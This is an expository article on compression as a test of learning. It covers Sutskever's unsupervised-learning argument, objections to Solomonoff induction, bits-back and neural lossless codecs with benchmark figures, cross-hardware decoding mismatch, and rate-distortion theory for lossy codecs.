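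Codelength and sample quality can give opposite results as tests of a model, though Burfoot describes them as strongly aligned. If a good image model is mixed with noise so that 99% of its samples are noise, every image keeps at least 1% of its former probability. Its codelength therefore grows by at most log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, out of perhaps millions. A model that only reproduces its training photographs has samples that look perfect, but it gives every new photograph a probability of zero.

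### Sutskever's argument about unlabelled data

In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them. Statistical theory guarantees that a model that makes few errors on the training examples will also make few errors on new examples from the same source, provided it has fewer adjustable degrees of freedom than there are training examples. No such guarantee covers a network that learns to predict pixels and then turns out to be good at naming animals, because it was trained on a different task from the one it is used for.

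OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed an explanation in a 2023 lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he argued that a good compressor, given two datasets together, will find and use the patterns they share.

Let X be a large collection of unlabelled photographs and Y the labels for a smaller set. The labelled photographs themselves are available to every program at no cost. The shortest program that computes Y from X has K(Y|X) bits. Now take any other method of using X to encode Y. Its decoder and its compressed file together form a program that outputs Y from X, so

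K(Y|X) ≤ length of the compressed file + length of the decoder + O(1).

Therefore, no method can beat the shortest program by more than the length of that method's own decoder plus a constant. Sutskever's way of putting this is that someone who had the shortest program would have no reason to regret their choice of method, because the program already extracts all the help that X can give.

A network can't take a million photographs as input each time it encodes a label, so he turned to compressing X and Y together. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the lecture, quotes the standard result that makes this possible:

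K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log K(X,Y)).

The shortest program that produces both datasets is about as long as the shortest one that first produces X and then uses it to produce Y. Y therefore adds only about K(Y|X) bits to the joint program. The saving compared with two separate programs is K(Y) − K(Y|X), which measures how much information the datasets share.

For example, suppose Y labels 1,000 photographs with one of ten kinds of animal. Listing the labels directly takes 3,322 bits. If the patterns in X allow a short program to sort the photographs into the same ten groups, the labels take only the length of that program plus 22 bits to match the names to the groups. If X is pure noise, it saves nothing. The guarantee is that nobody could have gained more from X, though the gain may still be very small.

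The argument applies to real networks only with two further premises. The first, a version of Occam's razor, is that a short code for the known labels leads to good predictions of new ones. The second is that gradient descent, the usual training method, comes close to finding the shortest program. In support of the second, Sutskever argued that a network with many layers can carry out the steps of a small program, so adjusting its weights amounts to searching through programs, and that larger networks can search through more of them. As evidence he cited image GPT, a network trained to predict pixels that also produced useful features for classifying images.

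*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* describes pretraining and fine-tuning in the same terms, as a program that trains a network on X, adds a small final layer for the task, and corrects the remaining errors. The program has to contain the training procedure and the final layer, but not the millions of weights learned from X, because it has access to X. The post treats gradient descent as a decent way to search for programs because it has worked in practice, and notes that the theory ignores how long a program runs.

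Running time can make the guarantee useless. Suppose that X consists of 1,000 files from a pseudorandom generator and Y of their 256-bit seeds. K(Y|X) is only a few thousand bits, since a program can try every seed, while Y on its own takes 256,000 bits. But no fast learner can get any help from X, so the premise about gradient descent cannot hold for all data. Whether it holds for photographs has to be tested by experiment. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts another objection, raised by someone in the audience, that the order of the data affects how a network trains but makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity.

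### Why images, audio and video

All three arguments favour data that are plentiful and full of regularities. In Burfoot's method, a model of 100 million bits is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more than 100 million bits. Labels contain too little information for that. A million labels drawn from 1,000 categories contain at most 10 million bits, half the size of one uncompressed photograph of 20 million bits. Labels are also slow to produce. Burfoot cites a study of edge detection in which people took three to four hours to mark the edges in one image of 512 by 512 pixels. A camera records without supervision, and researchers can use one unlabelled database to compare many techniques.

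Physical regularities suit this kind of learning because they have short descriptions and apply everywhere. A rule for how rigid objects move takes up bits only once but saves some in every frame. If two cameras stand side by side, a compressor that estimates the distance of each object can predict most of the second image from the first. Burfoot also proposes compressing footage from cameras on New York taxis, where a three-dimensional model of the city would help to predict which building appears round the next corner.

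The same holds for sound. Burfoot suggests placing microphones in treetops, where much of the variation comes from birds. A good compressor of these recordings would have to distinguish songs from calls and learn which species live where. A good compressor of recorded music would need models of harmony, rhythm and the sound of each instrument. In Sutskever's terms, such recordings are a rich X for any later task that involves birds, instruments or streets.

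However, a regularity helps only a learner that can find it. In the epiplexity measurements described earlier, over 99% of the information in small images was unpredictable detail, and text had more learnable structure per token. A model learns very little from a single pixel, so the case for images, audio and video rests on their large quantity and on what they depict.

### Dependence on the universal machine

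M depends on the choice of universal machine, which can reverse a prediction. On an ordinary machine, "zeros forever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones". Neth points out that the second program is shorter on a "gruesome" machine, whose built-in instructions favour the switch, so M predicts a one after ten zeros. The theory gives no reason to prefer the ordinary machine.

Defenders reply that the difference disappears with enough data. Any two versions of M give positive probability to the same events, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the predictions of two such predictors almost surely converge. But the theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, and real data are always finite.

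Burfoot's more practical reply is that with a large enough database, the length of a translator between programming languages hardly affects the comparison. In his physics contest, the winner leads by 5.5 billion bits, and no translator between ordinary languages is that long. An invented language could still reverse the result by including the loser's 6.7-billion-bit compressor as a built-in command. Burfoot proposes fixing the language in advance to prevent deliberate manipulation.

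### Whether Occam's razor is justified or presupposed

Some textbooks present Solomonoff's theorem as a proof of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor*, reconstructs the argument:

1. Solomonoff's predictors have a bias towards simplicity, since they give more probability to data with shorter programs.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable, meaning that their predictions converge to the truth.
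3. Therefore predictors with a bias towards simplicity are reliable.

Sterkenburg objects that we can describe the same predictors without mentioning simplicity. The predictors obtained by feeding coin flips to universal machines are exactly the weighted mixtures of all "effective" sources, those whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. Any weighted mixture is reliable if the true source is one of its components. The argument therefore shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable when the source is effective. He later added that the coin need not be fair. With a biased coin, a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone, but the class of predictors is the same. *Universal prediction* (2018), his thesis, also rejects the suggested justification of Occam's razor and questions compressibility as a measure of simplicity.

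A defender can answer that simplicity affects how fast the mixture learns. A mixture over infinitely many sources cannot weight them all equally, and a source of weight w incurs a penalty of log2(1/w) bits. Weighting by program length gives a source μ a penalty of K(μ) bits, which exceeds its penalty under any other computable weights by at most a constant, again of unknown size. Program-length weights are therefore a safe default for someone who knows nothing about the source, but this does not show that real sources are simple.

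The link between simplicity and probability is also weaker for less powerful machines. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines devices whose simple outputs can be rare. One is a finite-state transducer, which has only a small fixed memory. Predictions based on complexity were 63% accurate for this device when all outputs counted equally. If natural processes resemble such devices more than universal computers, a simpler hypothesis is still often more likely, but exceptions are not rare.

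### Computable approximations

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because M is uncomputable, and every computable substitute fails on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to construct such a sequence. Each step computes the substitute's prediction and appends the symbol with the lower predicted probability, or either symbol if they are equally likely. The substitute therefore never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it needs at least one bit per symbol forever, while M eventually predicts the sequence almost perfectly.

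Neth concludes that defenders of M face a dilemma. They answer the objection that M depends on the machine by saying that all versions converge, and the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that it can be approximated. But two approximations can have different blind spots, and then they are not guaranteed to converge. They may even have a positive probability of moving towards maximal disagreement as the same data accumulate. Defenders could respond that the approximations are only tools for calculating an ideal set of beliefs, but Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can hold uncomputable beliefs.

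Sterkenburg notes that for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Sutskever's premise that networks approximate the ideal compressor therefore has little content until someone specifies a machine and a measure of distance.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) does specify a measure. It considers a network trained on sequences from many sources, where each source is drawn with its own probability w. A perfectly trained network would predict exactly like the weighted mixture of the sources. A real network's expected loss over a whole sequence is η bits higher, which raises the bound on its total squared error for a single source from order log(1/w) to order log(1/w) + η/w. Solomonoff's weights set w = 2^-K(μ) for a source μ, so the bound becomes order K(μ)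 + η × 2^K(μ), and some approximations do have errors that large for infinitely many sources. If η is 0.01 and K(μ) is 30, the second term is about 11 million.

Averaged over the sources, however, the extra error is only of the order of η. If a source turns up once in a million sequences, wasting 1,000 bits on it raises the average training loss by only 0.001 bits. An approximate learner can therefore be close to ideal on common material but very poor on rare material. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of important tasks that are under-represented in the training data. If this makes no source more than C times as frequent as before, the error bound is then of the order of log C + Cη.

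### Shared bits and useful bits

An ideal compressor exploits everything that X and Y share, but much of this may be irrelevant to the task. For example, if the same camera took all the photographs, they share its faulty pixels. A compressor can save bits by learning where those pixels are, but this doesn't help with naming animals.

The useful part can also be extremely small. A million photographs of 20 million bits each contain 20 trillion bits, and the labels in the earlier example take 3,322 bits. If a compressor's output were longer than the ideal by 0.001% of the raw data, the excess would be 200 million bits, about 60,000 times the length of all the labels, so a nearly ideal compressor might still have missed everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

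The best reply is that a description of cats has a fixed length, while the number of bits it saves grows with the number of cat photographs in the collection. If the description takes 100,000 bits and saves 10 bits per cat photograph, the savings equal its length at 10,000 photographs, and beyond that point the shortest code includes it. For a network trained by gradient descent, the saving must also be large enough to influence training amid the much larger savings from edges, textures and smooth surfaces.

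## Working lossless codecs built from generative models

Arithmetic coding is enough to turn an autoregressive model into a working codec. Variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and diffusion models don't predict the next symbol, so they need other ways to turn their probabilities into bits.

### Latent variables and bits-back coding

A latent-variable model generates an item by drawing a latent y with probability P(y), then drawing the visible data x with probability P(x|y). For pictures of handwritten digits, y might hold the slant and thickness of the strokes. The probability of x is the sum of P(y) × P(x|y) over all values of y, which takes too long to compute for a network with dozens of latent variables. The sender could choose one value of y, encode it, and then use it to encode x. But many values could have produced the same picture, and the message would use bits to identify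 the one the sender chose.

Suppose that the latent y has only two possible values, equally likely, and that each gives x a probability of 1/4. Then P(x) is also 1/4, and the ideal codelength is 2 bits. Sending y takes 1 bit and encoding x takes 2 more. Bits-back coding recovers the extra bit by using the choice of y to carry other data. For example, the sender can choose y according to the next bit of a second compressed file. The receiver decodes y and x, then recovers that bit from the value of y.

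| Entry | Bits |
|---|---|
| name the latent | +1 |
| encode x, given the latent | +2 |
| bit of the second file carried by the choice | −1 |
| net cost of x | 2 |

In general, the sender runs a decoder on the bits of the second file to draw a latent from Q(y|x), an estimate of which latents fit x. The receiver encodes the same latent with Q and gets those bits back. The average net cost is

Σ Q(y|x) [log2(1/P(y)) + log2(1/P(x|y)) − log2(1/Q(y|x))] = log2(1/P(x)) + KL(Q(y|x)‖P(y|x)),

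where the sum runs over y, and P(y|x) is the model's true probability of each latent given x. An exact estimate gives the ideal codelength. Now change the example so that the two latents give x probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The ideal codelength is 1.68 bits, and the true probabilities of the latents given x are 4/5 and 1/5. A sender who still picks them with equal chances pays 1 or 3 bits for x, or 2 on average, after the latent's own bit has come back. The extra 0.32 bits are the KL divergence.

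The net code length is also the usual training loss of a variational autoencoder, the negative evidence lower bound. *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021) points out that training such a model therefore already shortens its bits-back code, just as training a language model shortens its arithmetic code.

*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the idea of bits-back coding to Chris Wallace in 1990. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied description lengths to a network's weights in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added noise to the weights to reduce the information in them, and adjusted the noise to balance that information against the network's errors. Brendan Frey and Hinton built a working bits-back codec in 1996.

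Frey also showed that a second file is unnecessary in a long series of items, because the code for one item can supply the bits that choose the latent for the next. Arithmetic coding makes this awkward because it decodes symbols in the order the sender encoded them, while the chain must be decoded from the last item to the first. Frey's workaround typically wasted between 2 and 32 bits per item. Townsend and colleagues removed this waste by switching to asymmetric numeral systems, which decode the last symbol first.

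"Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables Using Bits Back Coding" used a small variational autoencoder trained on the MNIST digits to compress the 10,000 test images to 1.41 bits per pixel, close to the 1.39 predicted by the model's loss. The general-purpose compressor bzip2 needed 1.42, gzip 1.64 and PNG 2.79. The method chooses each image's latent by reading bits from the images already compressed, and the decoder later recovers those bits. The first image has none to read, so the encoder started with about 400 random bits, which add little to the total when spread over 10,000 images. The latents are continuous and have to be rounded to a grid. A finer grid takes more bits to encode, but the method recovers nearly as many, so the extra precision barely changes the compressed size.

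These figures exclude the networks. The layer sizes that Townsend and colleagues report imply about half a million weights, or one megabyte at two bytes each. The compressed test set takes 1.38 megabytes, about 10 kilobytes less than with bzip2. The experiment shows that a codec can compress real data to about the size that a latent-variable model's loss predicts, but bzip2 is the better choice for a dataset this small because the weights take up far more space than the codec saves.

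Later codecs reduce the remaining losses. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) uses several latent samples per item, which shrinks the KL term towards zero as the number of samples grows. *Bit-Swap* (Kingma, Abbeel and Ho, 2019) extends bits-back coding to models with a chain of latents, where each layer generates the next and the last generates the data.

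### Codelengths from flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns data into numbers with a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve. To generate an image, one draws such numbers and runs f backwards. For d values on a grid with spacing s, the codelength of x is roughly

log2(1/p(f(x))) − log2|det J(x)| + d log2(1/s),

where p is the density of the simple distribution and the determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of f, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness always lies between 0 and 1/4, with all values equally likely. The function f(x) = 4x spreads it evenly between 0 and 1, where the density is 1, so the first term is zero. The stretch is 4, which saves 2 bits, and a grid of 256 steps adds 8. The pixel costs 6 bits instead of 8, as it should, since it uses only a quarter of the grid.

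Computers round the output of f, so running f backwards may not return the exact original. Integer discrete flows, which Emiel Hoogeboom and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by mapping whole numbers to whole numbers. A layer leaves half the values unchanged, computes a correction from them, rounds it, and adds it to the other half. The decoder can compute the same correction and subtract it.

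A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognizable remains. The noisy versions form a chain of latents, so bits-back coding applies, with the known noising process as Q and the trained network supplying P. The code length of an image is the sum of one KL divergence per step, plus the bits that turn the least noisy version into exact pixels. Each divergence is between the exact reversal of that step, which depends on the original image, and the network's approximation of it. If the final noise does not quite match the distribution from which generation starts, the mismatch adds a few more bits. The codec has to run the network once per step, both to encode an image and to decode it.

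### Delétang's text model on pictures and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues published the best-known demonstration with a large autoregressive model. They assembled a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches from ImageNet photographs, and English speech from LibriSpeech audiobooks. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia. They split the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each piece separately with fixed model weights, so a model could adapt to images or sound only within a single piece.

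According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla 70B compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG reached 58.5% on the patches, and FLAC, a lossless audio format, reached 30.3% on the speech. Chinchilla's figures in the paper's detailed results are higher, at 48.0% and 21.0%, but it still compresses better than PNG and FLAC. Selected results follow, as percentages of the raw size. The conventional compressors worked on the whole gigabyte.

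| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| small Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

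The specialized formats were weak baselines, since LZMA2, the general-purpose method in the 7-Zip program, beat both. It is still striking that a model trained on text could compress pictures. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up patterns from the bytes it has already seen without changing its weights. Consistent with this, compression mostly improved from the beginning of a piece to its end. A model can compress a greyscale patch well by using simple regularities, such as neighbouring bytes that tend to be similar and patterns that repeat at regular distances. The result is therefore good evidence of general pattern-finding but weak evidence of knowledge about what photographs show. On text, memorization may also have helped, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

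Counting the model's weights as part of the compressed size reverses the ranking. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total is 140 times the size of the original one gigabyte of text. Chinchilla saves 147 megabytes per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes before the savings matched the size of its weights. For image patches, it would have to compress about 1,400 gigabytes.

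The small Transformer compresses text best even when its weights count toward the compressed size. Delétang and colleagues trained it on enwik8, which is the first tenth of the test file, enwik9. The comparison is still fair because anything the model memorized is stored in its weights. But the model more than doubled the size of pictures and speech, because it had learned to predict Wikipedia text and, unlike Chinchilla, could not adapt to other data.

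### LMCompress

In *Understanding is Compression* (2024; journal version 2025), Li, Huang and colleagues replaced the plain text model with models suited to each kind of data. Their system, LMCompress, uses image GPT for pictures. For speech and text it uses Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 64 megabytes of similar data. The sizes below are again percentages of the raw data, converted from the ratios they report.

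| Data | Best conventional codec they list | Llama 3 without fine-tuning | LMCompress |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional photographs (CLIC) | 34.1 (JPEG XL) | | 15.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 49.0 (WebP) | | 21.8 |
| video, static scene | 25.8 (H.264) | | 12.4 |
| video, moving scene | 42.6 (H.264) | | 28.4 |
| speech, LibriSpeech | 31.0 (FLAC) | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| speech, LJSpeech | 31.2 (FLAC) | 24.9 | 16.1 |
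| medical abstracts | 23.7 (Brotli) | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| European Union law | 19.5 (Brotli) | 8.2 | 5.9 |

The speech results are the most informative because fine-tuning on LibriSpeech recordings alone shortened the files from LJSpeech, a separate dataset, by more than a third. The model must have learned something about recorded speech in general, which could be the typical shape of a sound wave or something about language. None of the figures includes the size of the model's weights.

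The image results are harder to interpret. Image GPT uses a palette of 512 colours, or 9 bits per pixel, whereas an ordinary colour pixel has 24 bits. Li and colleagues do not explain how the decoder restores the exact colours. Replacing each pixel with its palette number already shrinks a picture to 37.5% of its size, so if the reported sizes leave out the remaining colour information, the comparison with lossless formats is unfair. The tests were also small, using 10 megabytes from each image collection and two short videos.

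LMCompress compresses each video frame separately, without using the similarity between frames. Li and colleagues found that using this similarity did not help, even for recorded lectures. A model that processes one frame at a time cannot learn how things move, so their video results are not evidence for Burfoot's idea that compressing road footage would lead a system to discover cars and velocities.

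The LMCompress paper also describes its results as "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound", but no lossless codec can compress below the entropy on average. LMCompress only beat older codecs, and the paper's conclusion gives its expected code length as the cross-entropy, which is never below the entropy.

### The Hutter Prize and compressors that count themselves

Some contests add the program's size to the score, so that any knowledge stored in the program counts. The Hutter Prize, funded by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, rewards lossless compression of enwik9 and scores each entry by the combined size of its compressor and self-extracting archive. If the previous record is L and the new total is S, the winner receives 500,000 × (L − S)/L euros, provided the improvement is at least 1%. Entrants may tune their programs to this file because any facts about it that they build in add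 to the total.

As of June 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Bowery (2024), in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, divides this into 441,463 bytes for the compressor and 110,351,665 for the archive. The program, fx2-cmix, is a version of cmix, which blends the predictions of a large number of small models, many of which look up what followed similar passages earlier in the file. To beat the record, a new entry must be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes, use less than 10 gigabytes of memory and finish within about 50 hours. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, adds a small neural network with 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance.

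The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without limits on time or memory. In March 2026 its leader was nncp, a Transformer that learns while it compresses, with a total of 107,261,318 bytes. In September, Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) reached 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per character, which put it in second place at the time. By late November, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026), a dozen hybrid programs had better scores, but tufazip was still the best that relied on a neural network alone.

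Tufazip combines a two-part code with a prequential one. Its Transformer has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take three times as much space as the entire compressed file. The archive instead contains a starting model of 34 million parameters, compressed to 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies two pretrained layers to make twelve and keeps training them as it works through the text.

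| Codec for enwik9 | Percent of raw size, with the decoder counted |
|---|---|
| tufazip | 10.5 |
| nncp | 10.7 |
| cmix, without the prize's limits | 10.8 |
| fx2-cmix, prize record | 11.1 |
| small Transformer with fixed weights | 17.7 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 |

Large pretrained models can also achieve respectable totals if their weights are small enough. Tsai (2026) reached about 18% on the same file using a language model without further training. This is similar to the small Transformer's result, but much worse than the results of programs that learn as they go.

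At the top of the table, a large collection of simple predictors achieves a codelength within about 5% of a Transformer's, although the two work very differently. We should therefore be careful about inferring how a model works from its codelength.

### Speed

Tufazip takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 graphics processors to compress the gigabyte, and another week to restore it. At that speed, roughly 1,650 bytes per second, one second of uncompressed high-definition video would take more than a day. The unrestricted cmix is about as slow and uses 31 gigabytes of memory. Decoding takes as long as encoding in these systems because the decoder has to repeat every prediction, and it cannot start one until it has recovered the preceding symbols.

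Faster neural compressors lose most of the compression advantage. StateSMix (Tacconelli, 2026) handles about 2,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It beats the standard program xz by 8.7% on the first megabyte of enwik8, but by only 0.7% on the first ten megabytes.

### When two machines compute different probabilities

Unlike older formats, neural codecs may also fail to decode a file on a different graphics chip or software version from the one that encoded it. The decoder must reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly, but a neural network adds up long lists of rounded numbers, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Different chips and software versions use different orders. With three significant digits, for instance, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first.

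Arithmetic coding magnifies such discrepancies. As the decoder recovers symbols, it works within a smaller and smaller interval, whose width halves with every bit of the file. After 20 bits the interval is about a millionth wide, so a boundary error of a millionth is about as large as the interval itself. The decoder then outputs a wrong symbol, the network receives the wrong context, and the rest of the output is nonsense.

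*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, January 2026) proposes a remedy called PMATIC. It writes each token as a string of bits and rounds the predicted probability of each bit, so that both machines end up with the same number. Two nearly equal values can still round to different numbers, so the encoder also sends a "helper bit" each time.

Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and the two machines never differ by more than 0.001. If the encoder computes 0.3204, the decoder's value must also lie between 0.3 and 0.4, so the helper bit is 0 and both use the middle of the bin, 0.35. If the encoder computes 0.3004, the decoder may have 0.2998, which lies in the next bin. The helper bit is then 1, and both use the border, 0.3. Adler and Tang prove that decoding always succeeds if the discrepancy stays within the chosen limit and the bins are more than four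 times as wide as that limit. Helper bits are nearly always 0, so arithmetic coding stores them in little space.

They tested the method with Llama 3.1 on two Apple laptops with different chips, using 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short extracts from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Ordinary arithmetic coding failed on every file, and so did PMATIC with a tolerance of 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, every file decoded correctly. But in their larger compression tests, this setting raised the average compressed size of Wikipedia articles from 7.0% to 20.9% of the original. The helper bits made up about a third of the compressed data across the models and texts they tried, partly because the encoder assumed that 8% of these bits would be 1 when only about 1% were.

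Adler and Tang report that even this version beats cmix, which reached only about 36% in their tests. But cmix achieves 14.6% on the full 100 megabytes of enwik8. In Adler and Tang's tests gzip reached 48%, close to what Delétang and colleagues measured for it on separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, which suggests that the conventional programs were also run on short pieces. On a long file, cmix would probably beat the most robust version of PMATIC.

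Hu and Tang (2026) proposed another remedy in the same month, in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*. Their method avoids arithmetic coding. Every token has a fixed random bit string as its name. The encoder sends the range in which the token's probability falls, and then just enough of its name to distinguish it from all other tokens that the decoder might place in that range. This tolerates much larger errors, such as encoder and decoder probabilities that differ by a factor of three, but adds roughly two bits per token. With Llama 3.1 it compressed Wikipedia articles to about 20% of their size, compared with 57% for gzip. The method guarantees exact recovery only if the discrepancies stay within the assumed factor, and on real machines some did not. Decoding accuracy was above 90% in the better settings, but a codec that fails on even 5% of files is of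 little use for storage.

The alternative is to make the computation itself repeatable, which usually slows it down. The *cmix-obias* developer publishes the exact program and checks that different processors return identical results for the few instructions that might vary. This is practical for a contest with one file and one decoder, but harder for a format that has to work on every phone for decades.

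### Training on compressed text

The output of an ideal codec looks like random bits, so a second model could learn nothing from it. Lester, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how close a real codec comes to this in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*. They compressed text with a small language model and arithmetic coding, split the resulting bits into tokens, and trained larger language models to predict them. They wanted models that could take in more text at once by reading it in compressed form. With ordinary arithmetic coding, the larger models learned almost nothing.

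But the compressed bits cannot have been truly random. A larger model predicts the original text better than the codec's small model does, so the compressed file was longer than necessary. If the small model compresses the text to 1.2 bits per character and a larger one to 0.9, a quarter of the file is redundant. To find that redundancy, the larger model would have to undo the arithmetic coding and reproduce the small model's predictions. It did not learn to do this in ordinary training, so it could predict the bits no better than those of a pseudorandom file.

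The larger models learned well once Lester and colleagues restarted the codec at short intervals. They divided the text into stretches that each compress to the same number of bits, such as 16, and reset both the small model and the arithmetic coder at the start of each one. A given 16-bit token then always stands for the same piece of text, whereas under ordinary arithmetic coding its meaning depends on everything before it. The larger models now improved with size and predicted text much better than models that read single bytes, but not as well as equally large models that use the usual tokens, which are common words and parts of words.

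Ordinary tokenization is itself a mild form of compression. Delétang and colleagues compared Transformers trained on single characters with others trained on vocabularies of up to 20,000 tokens. The largest vocabulary improved the compression rate of a model with 200,000 parameters from 22.9% to 19.3%, but worsened that of a model with 38 million parameters from 6.4% to 9.0%. These rates exclude the size of the weights. Larger tokens fit more text into a model's context but make each prediction harder, and the bigger model compressed better when it learned the regularities directly from characters.

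## Working lossy codecs and generators for images, audio and video

A lossless codec has to reproduce a photograph's noise along with its subject. If each brightness value, on a scale of 256 levels, contains random sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2, the noise alone has an entropy of about 3 bits per value. For comparison, Chinchilla 70B compressed the greyscale patches in Delétang and colleagues' test to 3.8 bits per pixel. A second photograph taken a moment later would have different noise but look the same.

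Lossy codecs leave out such detail. Lossless JPEG XL needs about 8 bits per colour pixel for professional photographs, while the generative image codecs described below need half a bit or less. Uncompressed speech at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 384 kilobits per second (kbit/s). Recent neural codecs compress it to around 1 kbit/s.

### The rate-distortion function

TensorFlow's *Learned data compression* defines the rate of a lossy codec as the expected number of bits per sample, and the distortion as the expected error of the reconstruction. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate for a given limit D on the distortion:

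R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to an average distortion of at most D.

X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, and I(X; X̂) is their mutual information, the number of bits the reconstruction reveals about the original. As Blau and Michaeli explain in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019), this is the limit for a long series of independent samples, and exact formulas exist for only a few sources. One is the biased coin from earlier, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss. If one toss in 20 may be wrong, the limit falls to 0.525 bits. If one in four may be wrong, the sender doesn't need to send anything, because the decoder can always output "heads".

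For a Gaussian source, whose values follow a bell curve with variance σ², the formula for squared error is

R(D) = ½ log2(σ²/D)

as long as D is below σ². Above that, the rate is zero. The typical error is √D, so the rate is also log2(σ/√D). If brightness values vary by about 40 levels, a typical error of 10 levels takes 2 bits per sample, an error of 5 takes 3 bits, and an error of 2.5 takes 4. Halving the typical error always costs one more bit, whether or not anyone can see the improvement. A Gaussian source is also the hardest to compress for its variance, so no other source with the same variance needs more bits than this.

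Images have many components, which vary by different amounts. Suppose the broad areas of light and dark typically vary by 40 levels and the fine texture by 4. If the permitted typical error is 5, the broad areas get log2(40/5) = 3 bits per sample and the texture gets none, because replacing it with its average already keeps the error below 5. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives the general rule that the best code ignores every component whose variance is below a common threshold. Heavy compression therefore makes pictures look smooth, even when the codec is optimal for squared error.

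### How a learned codec works

In *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (Yang and Mandt, 2026), the standard design of a learned lossy codec has four parts:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latents.
2. The codec rounds each latent to a whole number.
3. A probability model predicts the rounded latents, and a lossless method such as arithmetic coding turns these predictions into bits.
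4. A decoder network turns the latents back into an image.

All information is lost in the first two steps, and the third is an ordinary lossless codec. Training adjusts the networks and the probability model together to minimize

R + λD,

where R is the codelength of the latents, D is the distortion, and λ determines how many bits the codec will spend to reduce the distortion by one unit. For the Gaussian source, the minimum lies at D = 0.72/λ. Setting λ to 0.0072 gives a typical error of 10 levels, and a λ four times as large halves the error at the cost of one more bit per sample. Most codecs of this kind need a separate set of networks for each target rate.

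Rounding makes the encoder hard to train by gradient descent, because a small change in a latent usually leaves the rounded value the same and so gives no information about which way to adjust the encoder. During training, rounding is therefore replaced by adding random noise between −½ and ½.

With this noise, the codec is a variational autoencoder. The loss of such a model has three terms: the bits for the latent, the bits for the data given the latent, and the bits got back. The third term is zero here because noise spread evenly over an interval of width 1 has a density of 1. The first term is the rate R. If the model assumes that each pixel differs from the decoder's output by Gaussian noise of variance s², the second term is the squared error times 0.72/s², plus a constant. This is λD with λ = 0.72/s². The lossy codec sends only the latents, and training counts the bits that would correct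 the remaining errors as a penalty. The web guide *Learned Image Compression* traces the most prominent learned image codecs to a "compressive variational autoencoder" by Johannes Ballé and colleagues.

The decoder of such a codec can also generate images from random bits. The images resemble photographs more closely when the probability model better captures the relations between latents.

### The rate-distortion-perception trade-off

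When many originals could have produced the same message, the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is their average. For a patch of grass, that average is a green blur that doesn't look like real grass.

Blau and Michaeli measure this defect separately from distortion. Their perception index is the divergence between the distribution of originals and the distribution of reconstructions. If it is zero, no observer can distinguish a collection of reconstructions from a collection of originals, although each reconstruction may differ from its own original. They add this requirement to the definition of the rate-distortion function:

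R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to an average distortion of at most D and a divergence of at most P.

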